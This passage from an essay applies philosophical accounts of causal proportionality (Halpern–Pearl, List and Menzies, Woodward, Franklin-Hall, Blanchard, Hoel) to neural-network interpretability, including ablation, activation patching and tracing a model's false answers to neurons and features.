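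The proportional cause is "*f* is at least 1". The definition doesn't allow this cause in the sum model, because "at least 1" means "1 or 2" and a cause can't contain an "or". To get it, we have to replace *f* with a variable *g* that is 1 when *f* is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. With *B* frozen at 0, *g* = 1 is a cause.

The difference matters for repairing the network. An engineer who hears that *f* = 2 caused the failure might lower *f* to 1, and nothing would change. In the network that failed on everything blue, using the larger dictionary of features made "blue square" the cause. That answer also passes AC3, but a repair aimed at blue squares would not fix the failure on blue circles.

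Proportionality also helps with causal chains. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, but it didn't cause the explosion. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the philosopher Neil McDonnell's explanation is that the cause of the explosion was the terrorist's pressing the detonator with whichever hand, and the bite didn't bring that about. Suppose, similarly, that an extra word in a prompt switches on *h*₂ when *h*₁ is already on. The word raises *f* from 1 to 2, and *f* = 2 is a cause of the failure, but the word didn't cause the failure.

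### When the backup can respond

So far the backup has been held at 0. If the backup can respond and the trigger is present, setting *f* to 0 switches the backup on, and the network still fails. "*f* is at least 1" then does not meet List and Menzies's condition (ii), provided that ablated runs count as relevantly similar situations. The mutual causal information between *f* and the failure is also zero, because the network fails whatever the value of *f*.

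Two other events pass both conditions. One is the presence of the trigger, and the other is that *R*₂, the state after the second layer, is at least 1. Plain proportionality therefore places the cause in the prompt or in the state next to the output, rather than in the neurons. It can't choose between these two events, since each occurs exactly when the failure does.

The two tests conflict because the Halpern–Pearl test requires the outcome to depend on the cause under at least one permitted way of holding other variables fixed, while List and Menzies's conditions don't hold other variables fixed. In the rock-throwing example, List and Menzies's test rejects Suzy's throw as the cause because the bottle also shatters when only Billy throws. It accepts "Suzy or Billy threw", which doesn't identify who broke the bottle.

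The two tests can work in sequence. One first finds a witness, then keeps its frozen variables fixed and lists all the values of the cause variable for which the outcome still occurs. In the network, with *B* frozen at 0, those values are 1 and 2, so the cause is "*f* is at least 1". For Suzy, with Billy's hit frozen at 0, the only such value is that she throws. This procedure removes the surplus detail from a Halpern–Pearl cause without losing the cause. But the dispute about whether it is fair to hold the backup silent while ablating the neurons still applies.

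### The variables objection

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't select a level of description, because a badly chosen variable can satisfy it perfectly. Suppose a variable has only two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at the first and ignores the second, so the values of cause and effect correspond one to one, as they do for "red" and "not red". One can build such a variable for any event by using the exact state that preceded it as one value and any exact state that would have led to a different outcome as the other.

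Activation patching with one other prompt produces a variable of this kind. The layer's state has only two values, one from each prompt, and if swapping them changes the answer, the score is a perfect 1. The experiment shows that the state made a difference, but not which of the state's thousands of details mattered.

The obvious remedy is to require that the variable's values cover every way in which the effect, or its absence, could come about. Franklin-Hall replies that this demands too much. The pigeon might also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. The best explanation of its pecking would then be that it saw red, or was given food, or was tickled, or had its cerebellum stimulated, and scientists don't explain things that way.

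Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers by comparing the information each explanation gives about interventions. "Red rather than not red" contains everything in "scarlet rather than cyan", because changing the patch to cyan is one way of making it not red, and it adds what would happen with other colours. The long disjunction, by contrast, leaves out the fact that changing the colour alone would have prevented the peck, because setting it to "no" means making sure that there is no red patch, no food and no tickling. In Blanchard's account, merging scarlet and crimson into "red" adds information because they exclude each other, while merging a red patch with food loses information because the two can occur together.

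Blanchard anticipates the objection that, in cases of overdetermination, changing one cause alone would not have prevented the effect, and replies that on Halpern–Pearl-style definitions, "red caused the peck" still implies that the peck depends on the colour in some permitted circumstances. The disjunctive claim doesn't imply this.

This is a good reply for the pigeon, but it still depends on the choice of variables. The values *f* = 1 and *f* = 2 exclude each other, so the rule allows merging them into "*f* is at least 1". But the same event can be described as "*h*₁ = 1 or *h*₂ = 1", and the two neurons can be active together, so this description merges separate circumstances, like "red or fed". Blanchard's rule therefore allows the merger if the model already contains the sum *f* and forbids it if the model contains only the neurons.

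Neural networks do offer a way to tell some disjunctions from others. "*R*₂ is at least 1" means "*f* is at least 1 or *B* = 1", which looks as contrived as the pigeon's disjunction. But the network adds these numbers and its output depends on the total, so an experimenter can overwrite the total itself. The only way to intervene on "red or fed" is through the colour and the food. The case for including a disjunctive variable in the causal model is therefore stronger if some later component uses it as one quantity. Whether one does depends on the network's wiring, and proportionality doesn't help establish it.

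### Are disproportionate causes still causes?

In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro argue against the stronger view that a cause must be proportional to be a cause at all. Suppose *X* = 3, and *Y* depends on *X* by a function that gives *Y* = 6 both when *X* = 3 and when *X* = 22. If a cause may include no more detail than the effect needs, we reach the seemingly absurd conclusion that "*X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6" is false, because "*X* is 3 or 22" would have been enough.

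Woodward accepts the point and treats proportionality as a matter of degree that can make one true causal claim better than another. He has also dropped the demand that a cause convey only relevant information. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, his later view permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. On that view, the three-valued *f* is as good as "*f* is at least 1", provided that one also states that the network fails at both 1 and 2. Woodward still objects to losing real dependencies, which Kinney and Lombrozo call lossy compression in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*.

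Others attribute the problem to how people talk. Thomas Bontly suggests that anyone who mentions a detail implies that it mattered, so calling "scarlet" the cause is misleading even though it is true. An engineer can sensibly read "*f* = 2 caused the failure" the same way. The claim is true under the Halpern–Pearl definition, but it wrongly implies that *f* = 1 would have been safe.

Gebharter and Eronen give a further reason not to make proportionality a condition of truth. In one of their numerical examples, a higher-level cause scores 0.085 and the lower-level state that realises it scores 0.069. The difference is so small that it would be arbitrary to call the first a cause and the second not. The lower-level state also predicts the effect better, removing 19.5% of the uncertainty about it, compared with 15.8% for the higher-level cause. They prove that if the lower-level state fixes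 the higher-level one, and the higher-level one affects the outcome only through the lower-level state, then the higher-level variable can never carry more information about the effect.

They also doubt that coarse causes are as insensitive to their realisation as List and Menzies need them to be. If an intention leads to an action with probability 0.70 when one neural pattern realises it and 0.69 when another does, its effect depends on the realisation. The same is probably true of features in a network, since later layers can read the same neurons along other directions. However, small differences between realisations will often not change whether the model answers or declines, which is a coarser outcome than the exact probability of a word.

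### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, at first with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, has defended the bolder claim that a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than the detailed one. Hoel's measure, effective information, is the mutual causal information when an experimenter sets the cause to each of its possible states equally often. Hoel calls an increase in effective information from grouping states together causal emergence.

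Suppose *B* is held at 0 in the example network and the trigger is present. Setting *f* to 0, 1 and 2 equally often gives 0.918 bits of information about the failure, while setting "*f* is at least 1" to yes and no equally often gives 1 bit. The coarser variable therefore has the greater causal power by Hoel's measure.

The gain comes entirely from the change in the experimenter's frequencies. At the coarse level, "no" occurs half the time, so *f* = 0 does too. Setting *f* itself to 0 half the time and to 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each also gives exactly 1 bit. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raise this kind of objection. They trace the problems in Hoel's account partly to averaging over detailed states and partly to the equal frequencies, which aren't part of the system under study. They add that an intervention on a coarse variable is ambiguous when its detailed versions have different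 effects, as with total cholesterol.

Hoel's defence draws on communication theory. A noisy channel carries more information when the sender chooses a good code, and grouping states is like choosing a code. This makes sense as a claim about how best to control a system, but it is much less persuasive as a claim that the coarse variable has causal power the detailed one lacks, since anyone who controls the detailed variable can use the same code.

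### Scoring the units of a real network

Nobody appears to have published proportionality scores for the neurons, heads or features of a trained language model. Scythia Marrow, Eric Michaud and Hoel tracked effective information between the layers of small networks during training. Effective information measures how strongly one layer's settings determine the next layer's, whereas proportionality concerns the fit between a unit's values and one particular outcome. Simoes (2024) describes preliminary work on "causal entropy" and "causal information gain", which adapt information theory to causal questions in interpretable machine learning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list the virtues that an explanation of a network should have. The closest to proportionality is simplicity, which they measure by counting entities or by the length of a description or program,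 but a short explanation can still cite a cause that is too specific.

Measuring proportionality would first require deciding how to describe the outcome. If a model gives a false date of birth, the effect could be "it gave this date" or "it gave some false date instead of declining". A low threshold for answering may be proportional to the second effect, but it is too general for the first because it doesn't explain why the model produced that date rather than another.

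Activations also vary continuously, so the investigator has to divide them into bins. Suppose a model gives the false answer whenever a neuron's activation is in the upper half of its range, and the investigator uses *k* equally likely bins. The proportionality score is then 1/log₂ *k*, which is 1 for two bins, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for 256, even though the neuron and the failure are the same. Comparing a finely measured neuron with a feature recorded only as on or off would therefore favour the feature for no good reason.

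These experiments are feasible. Ahmad and colleagues have already set single neurons to a series of doses and recorded how later units responded. For a confident false answer, one could vary the strength of the "known" direction in twenty steps on the same prompt, once with later units free to respond and once with them frozen at their original values, and record at each step whether the model still gives the false date. If the false date disappears below some strength, the proportional description of the direction's part in the failure is that its strength was above that point. Repeating the procedure on the neurons that write to the direction would show whether any pattern among them matters beyond their total. Testing one unit takes a few dozen runs, but twenty settings for each of ten neurons give about 10¹³ combinations, so anyone testing groups of neurons would have to sample the combinations.
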